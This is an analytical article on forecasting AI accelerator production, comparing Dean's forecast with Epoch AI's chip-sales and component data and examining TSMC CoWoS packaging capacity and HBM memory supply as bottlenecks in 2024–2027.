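Nvidia's B200 and B300 each count as two H100-sized chips and about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Switching from the B200 to the B300 raises memory demand by half, from 192 GB to 288 GB per package, but doesn't change any number in the forecast's table.

Suppose that every accelerator made in 2025 was a B200, every one made in 2026 was a B300, and HBM supply in gigabytes grew by a factor of 1.65, as in the forecast. The areas below are Dean's.

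| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip area in the forecast (H100-sized chips) | 9 million | 16 million |
| Memory per H100-sized chip | 96 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory needed | 864 million GB | 2,304 million GB |
| Memory available | 864 million GB | 1,426 million GB |
| Chip area that memory allows (H100-sized chips) | 9 million | 9.9 million |

HBM supply would be enough for 9.9 million H100-sized chips, 38% fewer than forecast. To avoid a shortage, it would have to grow 2.7-fold in the year.

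This result depends on what grows 1.65 times, and Dean's explanation gives no unit. If the figure refers to stacks, supply roughly keeps up, because the B200 and B300 both use eight stacks. But memory makers would then need about 2.5 times as many DRAM dies to make 1.65 times as many stacks, because a B300 stack has 12 layers and a B200 stack has 8. The deduction of 1.2 covers less than half of that 50% increase in layers. Over three years the deduction compounds to 1.7, which is closer to the doubling from 8 to 16 layers that Dean had in mind. The method is therefore weakest when a whole product line moves to taller stacks at once.

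The same thing had already happened with Hopper. The H200 has the H100's computing speed but 141 GB of memory instead of 80. Epoch AI estimates that the H200's share of shipments rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 25% in the third. Average memory per chip therefore rose from 83 GB to 95 GB, while H100-equivalents per chip did not change.

Dean expected memory per chip to rise. A later section of the forecast, about running AI models, lists 192 GB for the B200 and 768 GB for a Rubin version expected in 2027, but the production estimate doesn't use those numbers.

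### The forecast and recorded sales

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, last updated on 24 November 2026, uses nearly the same unit. It defines one H100-equivalent as the H100's peak speed on dense 8-bit operations. Dean's measure gives almost the same ratios between chips, because a chip's speed usually halves when the number of bits doubles.

Dean's and Epoch AI's estimates differ more in which chips and years they cover. Dean counts only chips with at least about a quarter of the H100's performance. Applied strictly, that cutoff would exclude Google's TPU v5e, Nvidia's H20 and Amazon's first Trainium, which together make up about 12% of Epoch AI's total for 2024 but about 1% for the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI's count starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, and it never removes old chips.

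Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, as of January 2026, add up to 9.7 million H100-equivalents for the first three quarters of 2025. Voronoi's chart *Ranked* gives 4.5 million H100-equivalents across five designers for the fourth quarter. The total for the year is then 14.2 million, which is 2.7 times the 2024 total and the same growth that Epoch AI reported in May 2026.

No full-year total exists yet for 2026, so the table's 2026 figure is 2 to 2.5 times the 2025 total. The upper multiple is the yearly growth in quarterly sales that Epoch AI found, and the lower one allows for a slowdown.

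| H100-equivalents | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Produced or sold in 2023 | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| Produced or sold in 2024 | 5 million | 5.3 million |
| Produced or sold in 2025 | 11 million | 14.2 million |
| Produced or sold in 2026 | 25 million | 28–36 million (extrapolated) |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million | 48–56 million (extrapolated) |

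Sales in 2025 were 29% above the forecast, and the real gap may be larger, because Epoch AI's model estimates that Nvidia sold 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive put the number at 3 million. Sales in 2026 would be as low as 25 million only if they grew by less than 1.8 times, which looks unlikely. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs through Broadcom, which handles their production, doubled between the second and third quarters to 2 million H100-equivalents.

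The 2023 error comes mostly from the estimate for Google. Dean attributed 0.8 million H100-equivalents to companies other than Nvidia, mainly Google, but Epoch AI estimates that Google received only about 0.2 million that year. By March 2025 the two counts of the stock are close, at 10 million and 9.6 million.

Comparing stocks is harder, because a chip that has been sold may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the working stock at the end of 2025 at 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. Dean's forecast of 18 million "available" H100-equivalents was slightly low if it counts all chips sold and slightly high if it counts only those running. If the working stock of 16 million grows by a factor of 2.6 during 2026, the rate Epoch AI reports for computing capacity over the past year,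 it will reach about 42 million, close to the forecast of 40 million.

Production beat the forecast because factories made more silicon than Dean assumed. The density of 1.22 for 2025 was about right, since a B200 has 2.5 times the H100's speed on twice the area, a density of 1.25. At that density, 14.2 million H100-equivalents take 11.4 million H100-sized chips, compared with 9 million in the forecast. In 2026 the difference grows. The forecast's density of 1.64 requires a large share of Rubin chips, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recognised any Rubin sales by July. If the average chip sold in 2026 is still about as dense as a B200, the year's sales need 23 to 28 million H100-sized chips, well above the forecast's 16 million. (Late Rubin shipments would lower that somewhat.)

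The forecast growth rate of 1.65 was too low for 2025 and probably for 2026, and any memory shortage did not hold output below the forecast. Counting chips sold, sales would need to grow by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.8 next year to reach 100 million by the end of 2027.

### Revisions by the forecasters

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes growth in computing power as mostly on pace, although progress across all its quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. The possible exception was the largest training run, since the forecasters' best guess was that no company had yet done one substantially larger than the run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. A global chip shortage can't easily explain the lack of a larger run, because chip production was ahead of the forecast.

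The project has since lowered its longer-term outlook, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI. In 2025 the project expected AI data centres to draw 435 gigawatts by 2030. It now expects slower growth, mainly because the supply of EUV machines is limited. An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 page gives the new figure as 300 gigawatts, about 30% lower.

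These gigawatt figures are difficult to compare with the original table. Dean expected 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while Europe 2031 puts capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, even though the stock of H100-equivalents was close to the forecast. Part of the difference comes from the power assumed per chip. Dean assumed 1,700 W for a B200, including its share of the data centre, but Epoch AI's rule of thumb of twice the chip's rated power gives 2,400 W. Converting the project's gigawatts into chips at Dean's 1,700 W would therefore give too many chips.

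## Epoch AI's accounting of components used in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's AI Chip Components model, released in 2026, covers the components used in Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI works backwards from accelerators sold to components used, then compares the results with world supply in each quarter to address which input ran out first. Its 2024 projection and Dean's forecast can't be used for this because each assumed the same growth rate for packaging and memory. Forecasters can calibrate their own models against the 2026 model, though nearly all of its numbers are estimates.

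### Estimating world supply

For logic, Epoch AI again divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price. For the fourth quarter of 2025, the calculation is:

> N3: $8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 = 400,000 wafers
>
> N5: $10.08 billion ÷ $17,500 = 576,000 wafers

Dividing by TSMC's share of about 90% gives a world supply of 1.085 million.

The accuracy of the result depends on the assumed prices. Epoch AI's count of N3 wafers for 2025 exceeds SemiAnalysis's in every quarter, by 13% in the first and 4% in the last. The counts for those quarters would match if the average N3 wafer had cost about $22,700 in the first, above the top of Epoch AI's price range, and $20,800 in the fourth. Epoch AI suggests that the real average price changed as TSMC sold different mixes of N3 variants to different customers.

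TSMC discloses nothing comparable for CoWoS, so Epoch AI interpolates linearly between the year-end capacity estimates, assuming TSMC added equipment at a steady pace.

Epoch AI estimates total HBM revenue by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share, as estimated by the research firm Counterpoint. SK hynix disclosed that HBM made up about 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron reported HBM revenue of more than $1 billion in one quarter of its 2025 financial year and nearly $2 billion two quarters later. Dividing by a small market share magnifies any error in it. If a supplier earns $2 billion, a 20% share implies a $10 billion market, but a 22% share implies $9.1 billion. Epoch AI therefore checks that its quarterly estimates add up to roughly the annual market totals Micron has stated, $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025,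 and trusts those totals more than any single quarter's estimate.

| Quarter | Leading-edge logic, world (thousand wafers) | HBM, world ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q1 | 466 | 2.5 |
| 2024 Q2 | 566 | 3.5 |
| 2024 Q3 | 626 | 4.9 |
| 2024 Q4 | 837 | 7.5 |
| 2025 Q1 | 762 | 6.5 |
| 2025 Q2 | 927 | 7.9 |
| 2025 Q3 | 1,055 | 9.5 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,085 | 11.2 |

### From chips sold to components used

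To match sales with supply, Epoch AI assumes a lag of 10 weeks for logic and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. A quarter has 13 weeks, so for chips sold in a given quarter, it assigns 77% of the logic wafers to the quarter before and the rest to the same quarter. For packaging and memory, it assigns two thirds to the quarter before.

Epoch AI starts the lags at points that match the supply figures. Logic supply comes from revenue on wafers that TSMC has shipped, so Epoch AI counts a logic wafer on the day TSMC finishes it. CoWoS supply is the capacity of a production line, so Epoch AI counts a package and its memory when the package enters the line.

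The B300 uses much larger shares of the world's packaging and memory supply than of its logic supply. At the yields assumed in the B300 example, one million units take 58,000 logic wafers, 69,000 packaging wafers and 320 million GB of HBM. These amounts equal 5% of the world's logic supply in the fourth quarter of 2025, 35% of its packaging supply and 43% of its memory supply. At an illustrative $15 per gigabyte, the memory costs $4.8 billion.

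The memory estimate is less certain for older Nvidia chips, because Nvidia's accounts combine the H100 with the H200, which has 76% more memory. Epoch AI infers from press and analyst reports that the H200 made up about 55% of these combined shipments in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 85% in the following quarter. An error of ten percentage points in the 55% figure would change the average memory per chip by about 5%.

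Sales also leave out chips that have been built but not sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, valued at production cost. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of this to GPUs and converts that share into a number of chips using its estimates of each model's cost. Finished chips have used all three inputs. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of unfinished chips have reached packaging, because packaging takes longer than the testing and dicing that come before it. It also assumes that HBM makes up half of the GPU-related raw materials.

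Epoch AI's estimates for the other designers are rougher. AMD doesn't say how much of its inventory is AI accelerators, so Epoch AI assumes between 15% and 70%. Google and Amazon leave finished chips on their manufacturing partners' books, so Epoch AI estimates their production in late 2025 from expected sales in early 2026. It estimates 390,000 chips for Amazon by extending Trainium2's 17% quarterly growth, and 441,000 for Google based on Broadcom's revenue guidance.

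Export controls created another group of chips that never appeared in sales. In April 2025 the United States restricted exports of the H20, a GPU that Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per chip, that is 600,000 to 700,000 H20s. Independent reports gave the same range, which lends some support to the cost estimates. Epoch AI adds these chips to its count, along with $800 million of AMD's MI308X and about 700,000 H200s that, according to Reuters, Nvidia still held at the end of 2025.

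Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each uncertain input a range, draws a random value from each range and recalculates the shares, repeating this 10,000 times. It publishes the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. In a related analysis of 2025, Epoch AI drew every input independently, which makes the range too narrow if errors are correlated, for example if the assumed yields of the B200 and the B300 are both too high.

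### What the four designers used

| | Share of world supply, 2024 | Share of world supply, 2025 | Spending, 2024 | Spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | 7% | 10% | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| CoWoS | – | 87% | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| HBM | 66% | 90% | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Other parts | – | – | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | | | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

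The spending covers only the accelerators, not servers, networking or buildings. Memory accounts for nearly two thirds of the increase in spending. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the ranges for these shares are 48% to 56% and 60% to 67%, so the rise is clear. The ranges overlap only if the errors in the cost of memory and in the cost of everything else are both extreme and in opposite directions.

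Nvidia caused most of this. Its memory consumption rose from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion. Its share of world HBM rose from 46% to 69%, while its share of CoWoS rose only from 53% to 59%. By the fourth quarter of 2025, the memory-heavy B300 made up 63% of the GPUs Nvidia sold.

Forecasters can use these shares to check other models. The 2025 figures imply about 380,000 logic wafers and 560,000 CoWoS wafers, or roughly 1.5 packaging wafers per logic wafer. The B300 alone needs about 1.2 under the example's assumptions. If a forecast for a similar mix of chips needs, say, three packaging wafers per logic wafer, its die count or interposer size is probably wrong.

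Epoch AI compares its results with estimates by JP Morgan, TrendForce and the smaller firm Global Semi Research:

| 2025 | CoWoS wafers, Epoch AI | CoWoS wafers, others | HBM share, Epoch AI | HBM share, TrendForce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 377,000 | – | 69% | 68% |
| Google | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research), 96,000 (JP Morgan) | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) | 7% | 10% |
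| Amazon | – | – | 6% | 8% |

JP Morgan's figure for Nvidia in 2024 is 192,000 CoWoS wafers, close to Epoch AI's 187,000. The largest disagreement is over Google, for which JP Morgan's 2024 figure is 70,000 wafers and Epoch AI's is 51,000. JP Morgan counts everything Broadcom orders, which may include chips for Meta, but it doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap this explains.

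Epoch AI also cites estimates of the designers' shares of CoWoS from SemiWiki, an industry website. Agreement with SemiWiki is weaker evidence because the model uses it as one of the sources for year-end capacity, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

### Why Epoch AI gives 10%, 11% and 12% for logic

Epoch AI has published three figures for the share of leading-edge logic that the four designers used. The model's methodology gives 10% for 2025, the post announcing the model gives 11% for 2024 and 2025, and the related analysis of 2025 gives 12%.

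Most of the difference between 10% and 12% probably comes from timing. The related analysis uses a 16-week logic lag, so it compares chips made for 2025 with wafers finished between September 2024 and August 2025. World output in that period was 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, compared with 3.8 million in calendar 2025. Dividing the same 380,000 wafers by the smaller total gives 11% to 12%. A similar shift explains why the CoWoS figure is over 90% in that analysis and 87% in the model.

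The related analysis also assumes that half of Nvidia's unfinished chips have used only logic, whereas the model assumes 30%. Logic-only chips are cheaper, so the same inventory value represents more chips and more wafers. The related analysis may also have used an older, higher estimate for Amazon. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 volumes from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, which would have lowered the logic share in any later calculation.

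Epoch AI's announcement doesn't explain the 11%. One guess is that Epoch AI divided the 2025 wafers by TSMC's output alone instead of the world's, which would give 11%. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison with packaging and memory, where the shares are about eight or nine times as high.

### The bottleneck moves from packaging to memory

| Quarter | CoWoS used by the four designers | HBM used by the four designers |
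|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q4 | 98% | 64% |
| 2025 Q1 | 99% | 85% |
| 2025 Q2 | 83% | about 80% |
| 2025 Q3 | 86% | 92% |
| 2025 Q4 | 84% | 97% |

(The HBM figure for the second quarter is what remains of the annual total after subtracting the other three quarters.)

Around the start of 2025, the four designers were using nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity, while about a third of HBM by value went elsewhere. TSMC then added packaging lines faster than the designers filled them. Memory supply tightened in the second half of the year, when production moved to the B300 and other chips with more HBM.

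The packaging figures for the two tightest quarters are uncertain. Using either end of the range of capacity estimates for the end of 2024, instead of the middle, would change the 98% figure to 92% or 105%. In the first quarter of 2025, demand exceeds supply in a substantial share of Epoch AI's random draws, which can't have happened.

The 2024 total is also hard to reconcile with the method. Nvidia's 187,000 wafers and 53.4% share imply a world supply of 350,000 CoWoS wafers that year, but a straight line between the middle year-end estimates gives only 312,000. With the lower supply, use at the end of 2024 would be well above 100%. Either TSMC had more capacity than the year-end estimates, or the designers used less of it than Epoch AI calculates. The direction of the change is still believable, because TSMC's chief executive repeatedly said that CoWoS was sold out.

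Evidence from outside the model also points to a memory shortage in late 2025. SK hynix and Micron had sold all their output for the year. Customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and even its EUV lithography machines, which they would be unlikely to do if another input were limiting them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) calls HBM perhaps the most binding constraint at that time, and quotes a Micron executive who had not seen a larger gap between supply and demand in 25 years in the industry.

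Huxiu's *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026), a Chinese article on the chip shortage, argues that electricity for data centres was the main limit on AI computing in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production became the tightest limit only in 2026. This account and Epoch AI's can both be right, because Epoch AI's model ranks the components of a chip and does not measure whether data centres had enough power to run the chips. Companies short of power could still have ordered every accelerator they could get.

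### Chinese stockpiling and the unexplained remainder

Epoch AI labels the supply that it can't assign to the four designers "Other". For both HBM and CoWoS, this category includes real purchases, idle capacity and error. In the fourth quarter of 2024, "Other" was 36% of the HBM market, or $2.65 billion.

Much of that memory went to China. US controls on HBM exports took effect at the end of December 2024, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that month. Epoch AI assumes 16 GB per stack, because Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator has four stacks and 64 GB, and a price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte:

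> 7 million stacks × 16 GB × $12 to $15 = $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion

These shipments would explain between half and two thirds of the remainder. The remainder fell to $940 million, or 15% of the market, in the next quarter, as one would expect if Chinese buyers had dropped out.

The four designers may have been short of suitable memory even though their share was only 64%, because the stockpiled Chinese purchases were probably HBM2E, an older generation than the HBM3E in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. A single total for HBM would not reveal a shortage of HBM3E if there was a surplus of HBM2E.

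For 2025 as a whole, about 10% of HBM remains unassigned. Epoch AI puts the chance that the four designers' demand exceeded total supply at 5% for HBM and about zero for CoWoS, so the four probably did not use all of the HBM. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) names Meta and Huawei as emerging large buyers, and Epoch AI's model includes neither. But TrendForce's shares for the four designers add up to 95%, which would leave only about 5% unassigned.

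### When a fully used input is not the limit

A high share of use suggests, but doesn't prove, that an input is binding, because companies also buy components they don't immediately need.

Nvidia held raw materials worth $3.8 billion in January 2026. Under Epoch AI's middle assumptions, about $1.4 billion of that was HBM for GPUs, of which Nvidia bought $1 billion in the fourth quarter, equal to 9% of that quarter's HBM market. Counting only the memory that went into packages lowers the four designers' share of supply from 97% to about 88%. Nvidia may have needed some of the stored memory to keep production running, or it may have bought early because it expected a shortage. In either case, the stored stacks were not limiting its output that quarter.

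Another weakness of the 97% figure is that the estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 is probably a little high. With an eight-week lag, most of the memory in chips sold in early 2026 belongs to that quarter, but Epoch AI didn't have Nvidia's sales for early 2026 when it built the model, so it used the January inventory instead. That inventory dates from nearly four weeks after the quarter ended, so it includes some components that Nvidia used in January.

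Packaging had a similar complication a year earlier. In the months when CoWoS capacity was tightest, TSMC was packaging the H20s that Nvidia later wrote off. At an illustrative 30 packages per wafer, 650,000 H20s would have taken about 22,000 CoWoS wafers, or roughly a tenth of capacity over the two quarters. Packaging may well have limited the number of accelerators built, but part of the shortage for customers outside China came from Nvidia's decision to make chips it then couldn't sell.

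A component can be a bottleneck even when the share used is below 100%. CoWoS-L was reportedly still in short supply in mid-2025, even though the four designers were using well under 90% of CoWoS as a whole.

### Dollars and gigabytes

Epoch AI measures the supply of HBM by memory makers' revenue from it, and demand by multiplying gigabytes by an assumed price for each generation of HBM. If the assumed prices are 10% too high, the model overstates demand by 10% but leaves supply unchanged, so demand that was actually 88% of supply would appear as 97%.

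Prices also make it hard to tell how much memory production grew. The HBM market grew by 94% in value in 2025. TrendForce (2025) projected that AI chips would raise HBM demand by more than 130% that year, while HBM3E prices rose 5% to 10%. These figures seem to conflict, because selling 130% more memory at higher prices should have raised revenue by far more than 94%.

Excluding China's purchases resolves most of the conflict. The four designers' spending on HBM rose by 160%, from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion. After adjusting for a price increase of 5% to 10%, the volume they bought grew by about 140% to 150%, which fits TrendForce's projection. The true figure is somewhat lower if HBM3E also replaced cheaper generations. The supply of memory for accelerators grew much faster than the market, partly because it included supply that had gone to China in 2024. That source of growth is nearly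 exhausted because the four designers already buy 90% of the total.

Estimating the number of accelerators from HBM revenue requires assuming a price per gigabyte. At $15, the $35 billion HBM market of 2025 would supply enough memory for 8.1 million B300s before packaging losses, and at $12, enough for 10.1 million. The assumption will matter more in the next two years because TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts that the average price will dip in 2026 and rise sharply in 2027 as the HBM4 generation spreads. Revenue growth would then understate the growth in gigabytes in 2026 and overstate it in 2027.

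## Forecasts built on TSMC's packaging expansion

Most forecasts of accelerator production start from CoWoS capacity. Nearly every accelerator passes through CoWoS and few other products do, so packaging wafers track accelerators more closely than logic wafers do. Equipment makers also talk to the trade press about TSMC's orders, which gives analysts early evidence of new lines. An analyst estimates TSMC's monthly capacity at the end of each year, converts those rates into wafers per year, divides the wafers among customers, and then calculates for each customer:

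> accelerators = CoWoS wafers in the year × customer's share × packages per wafer × packaging yield

This calculation applies the packaging part of the general formula to one customer, so the result holds only if logic dies and memory don't run out first.

### What TSMC says and what its suppliers say

TSMC publishes growth rates for CoWoS capacity but not wafer counts. At a symposium in May 2026, it forecast that this capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, which summarises Taiwanese press coverage of the same event, also reports a 98% yield for the largest package in mass production.

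TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) contains no CoWoS wafer count, and neither do the prepared remarks from October, which Zhang (张) reproduces in Chinese in *台积电法说会*. The count is also hard to estimate from capital spending. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, with 10% to 20% of it, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, going to packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. Chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts that TSMC moves money between these items depending on which tools are short.

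Every figure in wafers per month therefore comes from outside the company. The table's older column shows estimates from Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a SemiWiki post from about the end of 2024. The newer column combines three reports. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relays institutional investors' estimates from June. *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), on the Chinese financial website 东方财富网, relays what equipment makers told the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES in July. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) is an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report from September.

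| Year-end | Wafers per month, estimated around the end of 2024 | Wafers per month, estimated in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | over 30,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 120,000–140,000 (June); over 130,000 (July); 130,000 (September) |
| 2027 | – | about 200,000, with market hopes of 240,000–260,000 (July) |
| 2028 | – | 260,000 (September) |

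The forecast was accurate one year ahead but too low two years ahead. The midpoint of the old range for the end of 2026 was 100,000 wafers a month, and the current estimate is 30% higher. The 60% annual growth that TSMC announced in 2024 would have raised capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to only about 59,000 at the end of 2026.

These revisions suggest that the figure of 200,000 for 2027 may also be low, and the equipment makers described it as the bottom of the likely range. But TSMC raised its earlier targets while demand kept beating expectations, and it could cut or delay the next ones if demand weakened. Several of the reports may also rely on the same few equipment makers rather than independent sources, and DIGITIMES's English edition attributes the 200,000 to "market chatter" (Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in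 2027*).

### The 2022 base behind TSMC's growth rate

TSMC's growth rate offers a partial check on these numbers. Five years of growth at 80% multiply capacity by 1.8⁵, or 18.9. Dividing each estimate for the end of 2027 by 18.9 gives the capacity TSMC would have had at the end of 2022:

| Wafers per month at the end of 2027 | Implied wafers per month at the end of 2022 |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 10,600 |
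| 240,000 | 12,700 |
| 260,000 | 13,800 |

These starting points are upper limits, because TSMC gave growth as "more than" 80%, and faster growth to the same endpoint would mean a lower one.

A base of 10,600 is plausible because capacity would then have grown by 37% in 2023, to the roughly 14,500 that analysts estimate for the end of that year. A base of 13,800 would mean growth of only 5%, which is hard to believe for a year when Nvidia was waiting for packaging. If TSMC started from 10,600, capacity would have to grow by 90% a year to reach 260,000 by the end of 2027. TSMC could still describe that as "more than 80%", but 200,000 fits the wording better.

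This is consistent with TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), which reports that TSMC plans to expand CoWoS capacity by over 60% by 2027. A 60% increase from 130,000 wafers would give 208,000. However, both statements date from spring 2026, and in July TSMC raised its capital budget from January's range of $52 billion to $56 billion. The higher estimates for 2027 may reflect plans that TSMC made after the symposium.

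The check is also weak because TSMC may have compared average capacity over each year instead of capacity at year-end. If capacity rises from 130,000 to 200,000 during 2027, it averages 165,000, and the implied average for 2022 is about 8,700. That is also plausible, so the growth rate alone can't settle the question.

### From year-end rates to wafers in a year

If capacity rises steadily between year-ends, the middle estimates give these annual totals:

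| Year | Monthly capacity, start to end of year | CoWoS wafers in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 37,500 to 70,000 | 645,000 |
| 2026 | 70,000 to 130,000 | 1.20 million |
| 2027, lower estimate | 130,000 to 200,000 | 1.98 million |
| 2027, higher estimate | 130,000 to 260,000 | 2.34 million |

The 2027 total differs by 18% depending on whether TSMC reaches 260,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 or a year later. This gap is much smaller than the 30% difference between the two year-end rates because most of the extra lines would start late in the year.

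Accelerators sold in 2026 used packaging capacity from about eight weeks earlier. Shifting the capacity window back by that much gives about 1.09 million wafers for 2026 sales, 1.75 to 1.9 times the 580,000 to 625,000 for 2025 sales. Computing power sold has been growing faster than that. If sales in H100-equivalents follow the trend in Epoch AI's data and grow by a factor of 2 to 2.5 in 2026, each packaging wafer must carry 5% to 43% more computing power than in 2025.

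Some of that increase can come from replacing the remaining Hopper output, since a wafer with 16 B300s carries 40 H100-equivalents, compared with 30 for a wafer with 30 of the older Hopper packages. Accelerator designers could also use more of the available lines, since the four largest used only 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. Growth of 2.5 times would need most of these gains together, or substantial packaging outside TSMC.

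### Dividing the wafers among customers

Analysts publish estimates of the share TSMC allocates to each customer. Nenni's post lists such shares for 2025, credited to the newsletter SEMI Vision. The table applies those shares to 645,000 wafers and compares the results with Epoch AI's later estimates, which start from the number of chips each designer sold.

| Customer | Forecast share of 2025 demand | Wafers implied | Epoch AI's estimate |
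|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 63% | 406,000 | 377,000 |
| Broadcom (Epoch AI: Google) | 13% | 84,000 | 81,000 |
| AMD, including Xilinx | 9% | 58,000 | 55,000 |
| Marvell, Amazon and Alchip (Epoch AI: Amazon) | 11% | 71,000 | about 47,000 |

The forecast came within 8% for the three largest customers, which is good for one made before the year began. Part of the gap for Nvidia comes from applying shares of demand to all capacity, even though some lines stood idle or served small customers.

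The table also shows how easily a forecaster can count a customer twice. TSMC's customer is sometimes a chip designer, such as Nvidia, and sometimes a company that helps others turn designs into products. Broadcom's wafers include those for Google's TPUs, and Marvell and Alchip have both worked on Amazon's chips. A forecaster who adds one analyst's figure for Broadcom's share to another's figure for Google's counts the same TPUs twice.

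For a forecast of Nvidia's output in 2026, suppose that Nvidia gets 60% of TSMC's capacity, close to its 2025 share, and uses all of it for packages the size of the B300:

> 1.2 million wafers × 60% × 16 packages × 98% = 11.3 million accelerators

With the 90% packaging yield from the B300 example, the result is 10.4 million. Either number depends on Nvidia finding enough memory. Filling 11.5 million packages with 288 GB each would take about 1.4 times as much HBM as the entire market supplied in 2025, assuming an average price that year of $15 per gigabyte.

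Shares of CoWoS capacity change from year to year. In *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, Yang (2026) reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley revised its 2027 forecast in August 2026, raising its estimate of AMD's CoWoS use and lowering its estimate of Nvidia's share. Even if Nvidia's share fell from 60% to an illustrative 55%, its wafers would rise from 720,000 to 1.09 million under the lower estimate for 2027.

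The reason for Morgan Stanley's revision matters more for accelerator forecasts. The bank expects AMD to need more CoWoS because AI agents are increasing demand for processors, the general-purpose chips that run alongside accelerators. Until now, forecasters could treat almost all CoWoS capacity as accelerator capacity. If processors took 5% of it in 2027 (again an illustrative figure), they would use 99,000 wafers, enough for about 1.6 million packages the size of the B300.

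TSMC also changes its allocation during the year, so a customer's share of capacity published in January may no longer hold in December. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) describes TSMC adjusting how it divides advanced capacity in the third quarter of 2026 as major customers changed their orders.

### How short packaging is in 2026

Analysts sometimes forecast the shortage as well as the capacity. The investors whose views TrendForce relayed in June expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to shrink from about 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026. If customers wanted 20% more than TSMC's mid-2026 capacity of roughly 100,000 wafers a month, demand was about 120,000. With capacity at 130,000 at year-end, a 10% gap would put demand at 143,000. On these figures, capacity would grow by 30% in half a year and demand by only 19%.

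Later reports show little relief. Wei said in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth, and DIGITIMES still described CoWoS as in short supply in September. TrendForce itself expects the severe shortage to begin easing only by 2027.

Customers' demand figures are a poor guide to the shortage. Wei said that customers try to give TSMC honest forecasts, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Each chief executive plans to win market share, and they can't all succeed. TSMC therefore discounts the total and checks whether data centres will be ready for the chips. An analyst who adds up what Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD hope to sell will overestimate both the shortage and the number of accelerators TSMC would build if it had the capacity.

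### Larger packages mean fewer per wafer

Accelerator designers keep asking for larger packages because a larger interposer has room for more logic dies and memory. TSMC measures interposers in multiples of the 858 mm² reticle limit. The B300's interposer measures about 54 mm on each side, so its area is 3.4 times that limit.

According to TrendForce's account of the symposium, TSMC already mass-produces 5.5-reticle packages. It plans a 14-reticle version with 20 HBM stacks for 2028 and a larger one with up to 24 stacks for 2029. In October, Wei also mentioned a 9-reticle version in development.

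TSMC doesn't publish the number of packages per wafer, but the wafer and package sizes set an upper limit. The table gives this limit for a 300 mm wafer with straight saw cuts, an unusable 3 mm rim, and the most favourable shape for each package.

| Interposer size | Area | Packages per wafer | Share of the wafer's area used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 reticles (B300 example) | 2,916 mm² | 16 | 66% |
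| 5.5 reticles | 4,719 mm² | 9 | 60% |
| 9 reticles | 7,722 mm² | 5 | 55% |
| 14 reticles | 12,012 mm² | 3 | 51% |

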